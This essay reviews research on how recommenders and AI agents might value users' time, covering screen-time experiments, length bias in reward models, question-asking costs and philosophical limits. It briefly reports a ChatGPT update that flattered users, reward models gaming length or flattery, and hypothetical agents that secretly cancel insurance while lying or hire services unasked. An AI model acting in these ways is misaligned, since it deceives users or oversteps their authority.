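A 2020 experiment gives a rough idea of how much app use is impulsive. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override a limit once they reached it. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

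A person with perfect self-control wouldn't pay to restrict their own phone, so this is good evidence that some of the use was unwanted. The 22-minute fall probably understates the unwanted use, because social media is also habit-forming. Allcott and colleagues offered another group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted and was still 12 minutes a day lower four to six weeks after they ended. Using both results in a model of habits and self-control, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total.

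The 31% estimate depends on modelling assumptions. The sample consisted of volunteers who answered an advertisement, and reweighting it to resemble the American population made the estimate larger. Surveys guided participants through setting their limits, and the researchers expect that a limit feature alone would have had less effect. Short videos have also become much more popular since 2020.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, gives designers two reasons to be cautious about treating all 48 minutes as waste. First, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 for 13%, so a recommender that discounted everyone's watch time by 31% would be wrong about most of its users. Second, the estimated loss is small, at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 28 cents per hour of unwanted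 time. People apparently enjoy most of this time almost enough to justify it, and the last few minutes account for much of the harm.

### Return visits as a sign of value

If the length of a visit is ambiguous, the decision to come back may say more. In *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), the method ignores what users do during a visit when it estimates their preferences, and looks at when they return. It assumes that every visit makes another visit more likely for two reasons. An impulsive pull is strong at first and fades quickly, while the effect of having got something useful fades slowly. The rate at which a user returns at time t is

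$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[\alpha^1_{t'}\beta^1 e^{-\beta^1 (t-t')} + \alpha^2_{t'}\beta^2 e^{-\beta^2 (t-t')}\right]$$

The sum runs over the user's past visits t′, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past visits. Superscript 1 marks the impulsive pull, and superscript 2 marks usefulness. Each α is the size of an effect, and each β is the speed at which it fades. In the main simulations, β¹ is 4 and β² is 1, so after one unit of time 2% of the impulsive pull remains, compared with 37% of the useful effect. So a visit that still brings the user back much later was probably useful.

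Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data will separate the two effects. In simulations, recommendations based on the estimated usefulness gave users nearly the highest possible value. Recommendations based on engagement gave about half as much when impulses and considered wishes conflicted even slightly. The method failed when both effects faded at the same speed.

The method also needs a lot of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling the records of similar users, but this would help only if the platform already knew whose tastes were similar.

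In the social media experiment, participants' earlier use still affected their behaviour more than a month later, so a slowly fading effect might reflect habit rather than value. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. Return visits can also understate value, because someone who has fixed a dripping tap with the help of a repair video has no reason to come back to it.

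### A feed ranked by what users say they want

Platforms can also ask users what they want to see. For each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

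| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. But users barely preferred the tweets it chose overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list.

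Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user said they most wanted. It contained less anger and more happiness than the engagement feed. It had about as much hostility towards the other political side but fewer tweets from that side, so giving people what they ask for may surround them with views they already hold. The researchers could only rearrange about twenty tweets per user, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, and nobody used the third feed in daily life.

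Surveys like this reach few users. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests that platforms predict everyone else's answers from the answers of those they survey. An activity model would also need answers about a stretch of time, such as whether the last twenty minutes were worth it, because a user can say yes to each of a hundred tweets and still wish they had stopped after ten.

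### Long answers and the time it takes to read them

Chatbots have a related problem with text. People comparing two answers tend to choose the longer one, so reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains. The chatbot then learns to write more. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between an answer's length and its score, even in reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias. Some correlation is reasonable because longer answers are sometimes better, but training exaggerates it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training doubled the average answer of one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments).

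At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, the longer answer takes more than seven minutes to read, and the shorter one takes less than four. For a user whose hour is worth $20, the extra reading costs about $1.20. A reward model has no term for this cost. Raters do spend time reading, but it is part of their job, so a long answer doesn't keep them from anything they would rather do. They see the benefit of the extra detail but have little reason to consider how long it takes to read.

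The activity framing suggests what is missing. If an answer has a benefit B and takes t hours to read, its net value is

$$B - (m - v)\,t$$

where m is again the value of an hour as a resource and v is the direct value of an hour spent reading the answer. An engineer looking for one command in the middle of an outage has a high m and gets no pleasure from the reading. Someone who has asked for a bedtime story may have a v at least as high as m, and a shorter story would then save them nothing worth having. The time t should include follow-up work, since a one-line answer that sends the user off to search for ten minutes isn't really short.

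Most of the standard remedies are instead meant to produce a score that doesn't depend on length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists dividing the score by the answer's length, training the model to ignore length, and removing the effect of length statistically afterwards. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances the lengths in the training data and adds a length penalty to the reward model's training loss. A score that doesn't depend on length would rate two equally good answers the same even if one took a minute to read and the other five, although a busy user would prefer the shorter one.

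Dividing an answer's reward score by its length favours short answers, but not reliably, because raw reward scores have no natural zero. An answer with a score of −4 gets −0.04 per word if it has 100 words and −0.01 if it has 400, so the correction would reward a bad answer for being longer.

*Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing length may lead a reward model to rely more on other superficial signs of quality, such as flattery or a confident tone. It also cites tests in which two remedies more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* got better results by rescaling rewards during the chatbot's training. Answers first grew and then shrank, ending at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on a test of chat quality rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The additional thousand tokens were unnecessary, at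 least for this model. But the method applies the same pressure on length for every user, including both the engineer and the person who wants a story.

### When a question is worth asking

An assistant can waste a user's time by asking too many questions, or by asking too few and getting the task wrong. In 1999, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed weighing the expected benefit of an interruption against its cost. In the simplest case, where the user's answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask if

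$$p\,L > c$$

where p is the probability that its best guess is wrong, L is what a wrong guess would cost the user, and c is the cost of the question.

Suppose an agent booking a flight is 80% sure that its user wants an aisle seat, and getting the wrong seat would be as bad for the user as losing $5. The expected loss from guessing is $1. Asking would take 15 seconds of the user's time, worth 8 cents at $20 an hour, so the agent should ask. But if the user is learning a fugue and would need five minutes to regain concentration, the question uses $1.75 worth of time, and the agent should guess or wait until the practice is over. A time diary would miss most of this loss because it would record the user as playing during those five minutes.

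*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores how much effort an agent's questions require from the user. Each question adds 1 unit, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it isn't worth asking, for example because the agent could look up the answer. A language model makes these judgements. When people judged which of two conversations with the same number of questions took more effort, their answers matched the scores 75% of the time.

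In customer-service tests, agents with no limit on questions asked 2.84 per session. Limiting them to one to three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36% to 73% and preserved 86% to 94% of their task score. Having the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced that demand by another 13%, with little further loss in score. How often a model asked questions did not predict how much it gained from asking.

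Whether a limit on questions is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. Across the tests, limits lowered the average score from 49.4 to 44.7 out of 100. If the score is treated as a percentage chance of success, that drop costs a user with a $300 refund at stake about $14, which is far too much to pay to avoid a question or two. For a $5 purchase, it costs less than 25 cents. Zhang and colleagues don't decide which policy is better, but report the value of attention at which a user would be equally happy with either. The tests used simulated users, so they didn't measure the effect of interrupting someone who is busy.

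Other researchers penalize burdensome questions during training. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an agent loses 0.1 points for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require work, such as searching through code. It loses nothing for questions the user can answer easily. The table shows results on a programming task with vague instructions. A session counts as low-effort only if every question was easy, and as high-effort if the agent got the answer wrong without asking anything.

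| Model | Task score | Low-effort sessions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6% |
| Starting model, before training | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Trained without the effort penalty | 53.4 | 37.8% |
| Trained with the effort penalty | 56.3 | 75.6% |

The penalty doubled the share of low-effort sessions without lowering the task score. Without it, training made the model better at the task and slightly more burdensome to work with. Sun and colleagues also report that, in a study with real users, programmers were more satisfied with the trained agents. However, an agent can still ask ten easy questions in a row without penalty, unless the user has asked for fewer. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) found a similar weakness in a different training method, with which agents learned what to ask more readily than when to stop.

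Minutes and effort don't capture everything people dislike about these interruptions. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that when staff connected ChatGPT to the company's messaging system, people disliked getting requests for help from a coworker's ChatGPT, even for work they would gladly have done if the coworker had asked. The task takes equally long either way, but helping a colleague has a direct value that helping the colleague's software apparently lacks. The burden also falls on someone other than the agent's user, so an agent that counts only its user's attention has no reason to ask less often.

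### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company said it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came to do, and added, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." A similar standard follows from the activity framing for a chore such as summarizing an inbox.

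OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign of usefulness. Return visits have the weaknesses already described, and they are a poor measure for some tasks. Someone whose taxes an assistant does perfectly may not need that help again for a year. OpenAI also says it hopes satisfied users will subscribe for the long term, so it has a commercial reason to prefer this measure whether or not it reflects the user's good.

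The post gives an example of OpenAI missing its aim. An update earlier in 2025 made ChatGPT too agreeable, so that it sometimes told people what sounded nice instead of what would help. OpenAI withdrew the update and said it was changing how it uses feedback, to measure long-term usefulness and not just whether users liked an answer in the moment. The post includes no figures on how long people use ChatGPT or how often they get what they came for, so readers can't judge from it how well OpenAI meets its aim.

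At the same time, OpenAI began asking users during long sessions whether it was a good time for a break. The reminder has two buttons, one labelled "Keep chatting", so a user can dismiss it on impulse with one tap. This makes it much weaker than the limits in the social media experiment, which people chose the day before and mostly couldn't override. The 22-minute reduction in use in that experiment is therefore not evidence that the reminder works.

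## Where the two framings recommend different things

Counting a user's time matters only if it changes what the system recommends. To see when it does, suppose a user asks an agent about six decisions. The user works fixed hours at $30 an hour, would pay $15 for one more free hour, and puts the unpleasantness of commuting and of cleaning at $10 an hour each.

Four models could score the options. A goods-only model adds up what things are worth and subtracts their prices. A full-price model also subtracts the value of the time each option takes. A third model also counts the direct value of that time, meaning how much the user enjoys or dislikes it. A summed-experience model adds up the user's ratings of how each hour feels, from 0 to 6. The user rates an ordinary free hour 4 and an hour of commuting or cleaning 2.

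| Decision | Goods only | Full price | Full price with direct value of time | Summed experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a cheaper home further out | Move: +$300 | Move: +$90 | Stay: moving is −$50 | Stay: moving is −28 points |
| Add a second streaming service | Subscribe: +$76 | Skip: −$2 | Skip: −$2 | Subscribe: +1 point |
| Pay a cleaner $40 to save two hours | Refuse: −$40 | Refuse: −$10 | Hire: +$10 | Hire: +4 points |
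| Concert or headphones, $60 each | Tie: +$20 each | Headphones: +$20, against −$25 | Concert: +$15, against −$10 | Concert: 6 points, against 4 |
| Work Saturday instead of Tuesday for $30 extra | Accept: +$30 | Accept: +$30 | Decline: −$10 | Decline: −3 points |
| Replace a broken boiler | Replace | Replace | Replace | Replace |

Each point in the last column represents one hour that feels one point better. The example assumes the user's ratings match their dollar values exactly, at $12.50 a point, so the last two columns can differ only in how they count money. The summed-experience model counts money only when spending it changes how an hour feels, so it doesn't count the leftover money this user puts into savings.

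### A cheaper home further out

The new home is as good as the old one and $300 a month cheaper, but it adds 40 minutes of commuting on each of 21 working days, or 14 hours a month. The goods-only model counts only the $300 saving, so it recommends moving. The full-price model also counts the commuting time, but at $15 an hour that time costs $210, so the model still recommends moving. The user also dislikes commuting, and counting that dislike at $10 an hour raises the total cost to $25 an hour, or $350 a month. This is $50 more than the rent saved, so staying is better.

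The advice to stay depends on fairly small differences. Moving breaks even when an hour of commuting costs the user $300 ÷ 14 = $21.43. The table shows how far each of the agent's estimates can change before the advice reverses, if the others are correct.

| Estimate | Agent's figure | The user should move if it is really |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of an hour's commuting | $10 | below $6.43 |
| Value of a free hour | $15 | below $11.43 |
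| Extra travel per working day | 40 minutes | below about 34 minutes |
| Days at the office each month | 21 | fewer than 18 |
| Rent saved each month | $300 | above $350 |

An agent could easily be wrong by this much, since estimates of how much travellers dislike an hour's journey differ by far more between Santiago and Karlsruhe. An average borrowed from research therefore can't settle the question. The answer also depends on which hours the commute replaces. If it takes time only from late-evening television, and those hours are worth $3 each to the user, the cost falls to 14 × $13 = $182 and the user should move. Counting the omitted extra fares could reverse the full-price model's advice, because $90 a month would use up its whole gain.

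But mistakes close to the break-even point cost little. If the user's dislike of commuting is worth $4 an hour, staying costs them only $34 a month. If it is worth $20, an agent that ignored it and recommended moving would cost them $190 a month. The user's ratings of their present journey are probably the best evidence of how much they dislike commuting, and they could try the new commute on a few weekday mornings before signing anything.

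Standard economic theory predicts that people who choose long commutes get enough in return. If commuters could do better by moving or changing jobs, they would, and wages and rents would adjust until a long commute left people no worse off on average. Stutzer and Frey (2008), in *Stress That Doesn't Pay*, tested this with a German survey that follows the same people over time. They used 39,141 ratings of life satisfaction from 1985 to 2003, on a scale from 0 to 10. They deliberately didn't adjust for income, since higher pay is one way commuters might be compensated.

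Stutzer and Frey compared each person with themselves at other times and found that satisfaction was 0.20 points lower with an hour's commute each way than with no commute. That is about 30% of the fall they associate with losing a job. Commuters' partners were no happier, and people with longer commutes were no more satisfied with their homes. The cost of moving might trap some people in bad arrangements, so Stutzer and Frey also looked at people who had recently changed their home or job. For this group, the effect was smaller, at 0.115 points, but still statistically significant.

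Their preferred explanation is that people wrongly expect to get used to commuting. If so, a model that learned the cost of commuting from people's choices would also learn this mistake. The third model's $10 would be too low, and only ratings from actual journeys would show the error.

Stutzer and Frey also estimate that someone with the average commute of 22 minutes each way would need another €470 a month to be as satisfied as someone with no commute. They rightly advise caution about this figure. Over 21 working days, it comes to about €30 an hour, while the average worker in the sample took home €1,326 a month, or roughly €8 an hour. It is so large partly because extra income had little measured effect on satisfaction, so offsetting even 0.1 points takes a lot of money. The value of commuting time inferred from people's choices is much lower. Stutzer and Frey cite a research survey in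 which it averages about half the gross wage and ranges from 20% to 100% across cities. For the imagined user, that range is $6 to $30 an hour, which includes the break-even point.

Later research disputes the basic finding. Dickerson, Hole and Munford (2014), in *The relationship between well-being and commuting revisited*, compared several statistical methods for answers that have an order but no fixed distance between them. They found no evidence that longer commutes go with lower well-being in general. *Take It Easy!* (2026) returns to the German survey, with data from 2003 to 2021, and studies employees whose commutes changed because their firms relocated. The employees didn't choose this change, so cause and effect are easier to separate. According to its subtitle, flexible work arrangements "bust" the link between commuting and life satisfaction. An agent therefore shouldn't treat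 a long commute as bad for everyone, and should ask whether the user can choose when to travel.

### A second streaming service

The user watches television for 26 hours a month, late in the evening, when they are too tired for much else. The shows on their current service are worth $3 an hour to them. A second service costs $15 a month and has shows worth $3.50 an hour.

In the goods-only model, the new service is worth 26 × $3.50 = $91, as if the user would watch it in addition to the first. But the user has no spare viewing time, so every hour of the new shows replaces an hour of the old ones. The gain is therefore 26 × $0.50 = $13, which is less than the subscription price.

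A better goods model could avoid this error by learning from records of people who subscribed to both services that the second adds little to the first. The activity model doesn't need those records, because it can calculate the overlap from the hours. It can also evaluate switching from one service to the other, an option that the original question left out. If the two cost the same, switching gives the user an extra $13 of value a month at no extra cost.

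The full-price model gets this case right only if it values each late-evening hour at $3, which is what the user would otherwise get from that hour. An agent that valued every free hour at $15 would put the full price of watching at $405 a month. It would also advise against the subscription, but by the same reasoning it would tell the user to cancel the first service and stop watching television, even though they have no better use for those hours.

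The summed-experience model recommends subscribing because the new shows feel slightly better and the $15 would otherwise go into savings, where it doesn't change how the user feels this month. It would recommend the same if the service cost $50. To avoid this, the model would have to predict how the savings will affect the user later.

### Paying someone to clean

A cleaner charges $40 and saves the user two hours. The flat ends up equally clean either way, so the goods-only model counts the $40 as a loss and recommends against hiring. The full-price model values the two free hours at $30, which is less than the fee, so it makes the same recommendation. Once it includes the user's dislike of cleaning, the two hours are worth $50 and it recommends hiring. If the cleaner saved only one hour, that hour would be worth $25 and the model would recommend against hiring. The break-even point is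 an hour and 36 minutes saved.

The best-known experiment on such purchases appeared in 2017, in *Buying time promotes happiness*, by the psychologist Ashley Whillans and four co-authors. They gave 60 working adults in Vancouver 40 Canadian dollars on each of two weekends, once to spend on saving time and once on a material purchase for themselves. The time-saving services were supposed to free one to two hours, according to Harvard Magazine's *Cashing Out For Happiness*. Participants reported a better mood after buying time than after the material purchase. Marsden's *UX Happiness Insights* gives the average positive-mood scores as 4.00 and 3.71, a difference of 8%. *Exchanging cents for seconds*, Whillans's doctoral thesis, which includes this experiment, attributes part of the benefit to feeling less pressed for time and says that guilt about paying for help could undermine it.

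The experiment only partly supports the third model's advice. It measured mood soon after a single purchase, and participants were spending the researchers' money. It also compared buying time with buying a thing, but a user who turns down the cleaner can keep the $40.

Medical Xpress' *Using money to buy time linked to increased happiness* (2017) reports that when researchers asked 98 working adults how they would spend a $40 windfall, only 2% chose something that would save time. The researchers see this as a missed opportunity. But a $40 service that saves one to two hours costs $20 to $40 per hour saved. The imagined user, who values time at $25 an hour, would turn down many such services, and some of the other 98% may have been right to decide that the time saved wasn't worth the price.

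A much larger experiment in a poorer setting found no advantage to giving people time-saving vouchers. Whillans and West (2022), in *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor*, studied 1,070 working mothers in Kibera, a slum in Nairobi. For three weeks, one group received vouchers for cooking or cleaning services, a second received cash of equal value, and a third received nothing. The researchers had expected the vouchers to save three to seven hours a week, and recipients did report a much lighter burden of unpaid work. Yet at the end, the three groups didn't differ in well-being, stress or conflict at home. The well-being results were 41 times more likely if the type of help made no difference than if it did.

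Well-being rose in all three groups, including the one that received nothing, so taking part in the study may have helped, or life may have improved for other reasons. Cash also did no better than receiving nothing, although an earlier and larger experiment in Kenya had found that cash helped. The Kibera result is therefore weak evidence that free time is worthless to people with little money, and better evidence that reducing chores doesn't reliably make people happier, even when the chores take 40 hours a week.

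Survey results suggest that paying to save time has a small benefit at most. *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age* (Lok and Dunn, 2022) analysed answers from 15,545 Americans who had applied for a loan from one company. The 47% who regularly paid to save time were a tenth of a standard deviation happier than the rest, so a randomly chosen buyer of time would be happier than a randomly chosen non-buyer about 53% of the time. Within each income bracket, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap also appeared only among people who said they valued money over time, which is odd if paying to save time helps people because they value time.

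Stenlund, Guo and colleagues, in *How spending decisions shape happiness in everyday life*, studied 200 people in seven countries who had each received $10,000 to spend within three months. Time-saving purchases brought more happiness to people in the richer countries than to people in the poorer ones. However, only 34 people made any, and they chose to do so rather than being assigned to.

An agent that prices a user's hours might make leisure harder to enjoy by drawing attention to the price. FORRT's *Time, money, and happiness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that a 2016 replication of a study of this effect did not find the original pattern. So there is little reason to hide the calculation from the user. Showing them "two hours saved, at $20 an hour" also lets them correct the agent when it is wrong.

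### A concert or headphones

A user has $60 to spend on either a concert or a pair of headphones. Buyers rate the two equally, and the goods-only model values each at $80, so they tie. The full-price model adds the value of three hours of the user's evening to the concert's price but doesn't count the enjoyment of those hours as a benefit, so it recommends the headphones.

The third model is based on the hours themselves. An hour at a concert gives the user enjoyment worth $40, which is $25 more than an ordinary free hour, so three hours are worth an extra $75. The headphones add $0.50 to the value of each hour of listening, so they are worth $50 if the user listens for 100 hours before losing them. The concert is better in that case, but the two options are equal at 150 hours, and at 200 hours the headphones are better, at $100.

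Psychologists have compared spending on experiences with spending on possessions for two decades, and they usually favour experiences. In 2020, Amit Kumar, Matthew Killingsworth and Thomas Gilovich published evidence that the advantage holds in the moment as well as in memory. They recruited more than 2,000 people and found that people were happier when they spent money on experiences than on material goods, according to UT Austin's *Spending on Experiences Versus Possessions Advances More Immediate Happiness*. MinnPost's *Spending on experiences rather than things is associated with greater immediate happiness* (2020) notes that they measured happiness during people's daily lives, in larger and more diverse groups than in earlier studies. Kumar and his co-authors limit their conclusion to educated people in a rich Western country.

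A purchase that brings more happiness per moment may not bring more in total. Kumar, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, points out that people in these studies used their material purchases far more often than their experiential ones. Kumar sees this as a reason to shift some spending towards experiences, but for a model that adds up feelings, it could equally favour the headphones, which might give a little pleasure on two hundred mornings. Weidman and Dunn report in the subtitle of a 2016 paper that material purchases bring "more frequent momentary happiness". An agent that ranked purchases by how people felt while using them, without counting the hours of use, would favour short, intense pleasures.

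The advantage of experiences doesn't hold for everyone, either. Lok and Dunn describe one study that found no such advantage among people with the lowest incomes, and another that found none among people from lower social classes. Stenlund and colleagues found that experiences gave people more happiness than their other purchases, in a sample that included three lower-income countries. But most participants had university degrees, and spending on education and personal care also ranked high.

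This research also supports the activity framing less than it seems to, because it compares two kinds of purchase, while the framings are two ways of describing the same purchase. Stenlund and colleagues classified a games console as a material good and a surfing course as an experience, but people buy a console to play games on it. By the same rule, a piano is a material good. An agent that took the research to mean "buy experiences, not things" would recommend a concert ticket instead of a piano to someone who would have played the piano for twenty years. An activity model would count those twenty years if it had a sensible estimate of how much the person would play.

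### Saturday for Tuesday

The user's employer offers $30 extra for working four hours on Saturday instead of Tuesday. Total hours don't change, so the first two models recommend accepting. But the user's friends are free on Saturday and at work on Tuesday, and the user values a free hour at $10 more when it's spent with them. Over four hours that comes to $40, which is more than the extra pay, so the third model recommends declining.

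The best evidence that the value of free time depends on other people's schedules comes from unemployed people. Young and Lim (2014), in *Time as a Network Good*, used two datasets with more than half a million respondents to compare how workers and unemployed people feel over the week. Unemployed people's mood improves at weekends almost as much as workers' does, and it also falls when the working week begins, even though they have no job to go to. Young and Lim conclude that time is a "network good", like a telephone, which becomes more useful when more people have one.

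Time with others plausibly explains much of the pattern, especially since Americans rate every common activity as more enjoyable in company. Unemployed people may also feel less guilty about not working on a Sunday, when hardly anyone else is working, and there may be more to do that day.

The third model gets this case right only if it records who is there. If it lists all leisure as one activity with one value per hour, it will accept the $30 like the other models. A calendar often shows only that an afternoon is empty, so an agent could fill the user's free Saturday with chores to clear Tuesday evening and count the exchange as neutral.

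Young and Melin (2019), in *Time is a network good*, argue that a shortage of time is partly a problem of coordinating with other people, and that the standard working week helps to solve it. Agents could help by finding an evening when five friends are all free, but they could also make the problem worse. If each agent moved its user's errands and days off to whenever the shops were quietest, every user would spend less time in queues, but friends would have fewer free hours in common. An agent would need information about what the other agents were doing to detect this loss.

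### When time makes no difference

When the boiler breaks in January, all four models recommend replacing it. The user needs heat and hot water, and no plausible value of time or enjoyment would change the recommendation.

Time can also make no difference to the choice between replacements. Suppose two installers quote $2,400 and $2,700 for the same boiler, and both need someone at home for half a day. Since the time required is the same, the first three models favor the cheaper quote. They would still favor it if that installer needed a second four-hour visit, which would add only $60 at the user's value of time. The summed-experience model ranks the two quotes equally because the extra $300 would otherwise sit in savings. Breaking the tie requires a price comparison.

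Many purchases are like this, such as a replacement phone charger or a book the user has already decided to read. An agent that asked how the user felt about waiting for a plumber would take up their attention without improving its advice.

### A dog walker nobody wanted

The activity model can also do worse than the goods-only model. Suppose the agent notices that the user walks the dog at six every morning, that the walks are getting shorter, and that the user once wrote to a friend, "Dreading the walk, it's pouring." It puts the user's dislike of dog-walking at $10 an hour. A dog walker charges $18 an hour, and saving an hour seems to be worth $25, so the agent predicts a gain of $7 an hour and hires the walker for 20 hours a month.

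In fact, the user's enjoyment of the walk is worth $12 an hour to them, and the walk has become shorter because the dog is old. Saving an hour is worth only $3 to them, so the arrangement costs them $15 an hour, or $300 a month. The goods-only model would have counted a monthly bill with no benefit in return and correctly done nothing, even without any information about how the user feels.

The problem gets worse if the agent searches for chores to remove. Suppose it considers 100 activities, none of which the user would gain by delegating, and its estimates are typically off by $10 an hour in either direction. By chance alone, delegating the most promising one will look about $25 an hour better than it is. The agent will therefore tend to recommend help with the activities whose unpleasantness it has overestimated most. An agent using a goods-only model makes cruder mistakes, but it doesn't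 search the user's habits for activities to remove.

The agent can protect the user by requiring a larger predicted gain when its estimate is less certain, and by starting with something easy to undo. It could offer a dog walker for one wet morning and ask afterwards whether the user was glad to stay in.

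## Wants that are not ways of spending time

Suppose the user with the old dog also pays $40 a month for life insurance, so that their daughter could finish university if they died. Paying the premium takes no time, and the user won't be alive if the policy pays out. Unlike a commute, a cleaner or a concert, the policy may never change how the user spends their days, yet they would give up a lot to keep it.

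The activity framing depends on an argument that would rule out such cases:

1. Goods matter to people only because people use them.
2. Using something takes time.
3. So what matters to people is how they spend their time.

A piano that nobody plays and a beach house that nobody visits both fit the argument that goods matter only through use, and that use takes time. If the argument held for everything, a ranking of ways to spend time would cover everything people want. The claim that use takes time is roughly true, although a roof keeps the rain off its owner at all hours without taking up any of the owner's time. The claim that goods matter only through use is much more doubtful.

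### Seeing a temple and building one

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle comes close to treating human goods as time-consuming activities. He thinks it matters a great deal whether the highest good lies in having something or in using it. A person can keep an excellent character while asleep, but it does no good then. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where the crowns go to people who compete, however strong the spectators are. He concludes that the human good is activity done well over a complete life.

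Yet Aristotle opens the same work by separating ends that are activities from ends that are products, such as the ship a shipbuilder makes. Where there is a product, he ranks it above the activity that produces it. A shipyard that launches no ships in a year has failed, even if its workers enjoyed the year.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle gives a test for telling activities from processes. Someone who is seeing has already seen, and someone living well has already lived well, but someone building a house has not yet built it. Seeing is therefore complete at every moment, while building is complete only at the end. Burnyeat (2022), in *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, says that the passage appears in the *Metaphysics* but does not belong to it. Aristotle makes the same distinction in the *Ethics*, though, where he says that fitting the stones and fluting the columns of a temple are incomplete because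 each makes only a part.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya gives a modern version of the distinction, between telic activities (from the Greek *telos*, goal), which aim at an endpoint, and atelic activities, which do not. His examples of atelic activities in MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* include reading, parenting and spending time with friends. Most activities fit both descriptions. For example, Setiya is finishing an article, which is telic, while also doing philosophy, which is atelic.

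The difference affects whether a preference model can value a good by adding up hours. Someone who plans 100 hours of listening to music, each worth $10 to them, and stops after 90 loses a tenth of the value. An author who would value a finished book at $20,000 and needs 1,000 hours to write it might stop after 900. A model that assigned $20 to each hour of writing would credit the author with $18,000, although the author has no finished book.

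Setiya thinks a life built around goals is flawed because reaching a goal ends a person's involvement with something good. He compares it to making friends in order to say goodbye to them. He proposes finding value in the atelic side of what one already does, meaning the ongoing activity rather than its completion. Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day*, replies that the value of the atelic side depends on the goal. An accountant may do absorbing mathematics in order to swindle pensioners, but the absorption won't help if the accountant starts to doubt that this is a meaningful life. Kauppinen also argues that nobody can seriously work on a philosophical problem while thinking it doesn't matter whether they solve it.

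If Kauppinen is right, some activities are valuable partly because of the outcomes they aim at, which reverses the argument's direction. This would also affect what an assistant should do, because a model that stored only "enjoys working on this problem" would give the assistant no reason to tell the user that someone else solved the problem last year.

### Seven cases

We can test whether a want is only about how a person spends time by imagining that the thing they want changes while every hour of their life stays the same. If they would still object to the change, the want is at least partly about something else.

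Suppose an agent secretly cancels a user's life insurance but keeps telling the user that their daughter is covered. The user's days go on as before, with the same peace of mind, but the user would be furious to find out. A designer could describe the want as an activity, "looking after my daughter", but that covers only the hours spent arranging the policy, not whether she gets the money. Aristotle found cases like this awkward because he held that happiness is an activity. He thought it would be odd if a dead parent became alternately happy and wretched as the children's fortunes changed, but also odd if those fortunes had no effect at all. He concluded that they have some effect, but one too weak to make a happy life unhappy.

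A promise kept in secret is even harder to describe as an activity. Suppose the user promised a dying friend that nobody would read the diaries in a box in the attic. Keeping the promise takes no time. If keeping it counted as an activity, it would fill all 168 hours of every week, alongside everything else the user did. An agent that scanned the diaries to catalogue them would break the promise without using any of the user's time.

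The writer of the 1,000-hour book might die believing that the manuscript is safely at the printer. The book might come out, or the printer might lose the only copy. The writer spends the same hours either way. Describing the want as "writing" leaves out whether the book exists. Describing it as the hours that readers spend with the book includes that fact but assigns the value to the readers' time instead of the writer's.

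The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes the standard example involving the desire for a good name, Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman. He dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they have all been pretending for their own gain. His diary would record the same dinners and meetings as that of a man who really was loved. The label "having dinner with a loving family" distinguishes the two lives, but only because it includes a fact about what the family feels.

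The goods framing does better with heirlooms. Suppose a user keeps their grandmother's watch in a drawer and looks at it for two minutes a year. An activity model would value only those two minutes, so an agent told to reduce clutter might sell the watch for $80. A goods model at least records that the user owns the watch, but it would also treat an identical one as a perfect substitute. The user wants the watch their grandmother wore, and would object to a secret exchange even though they couldn't tell the difference.

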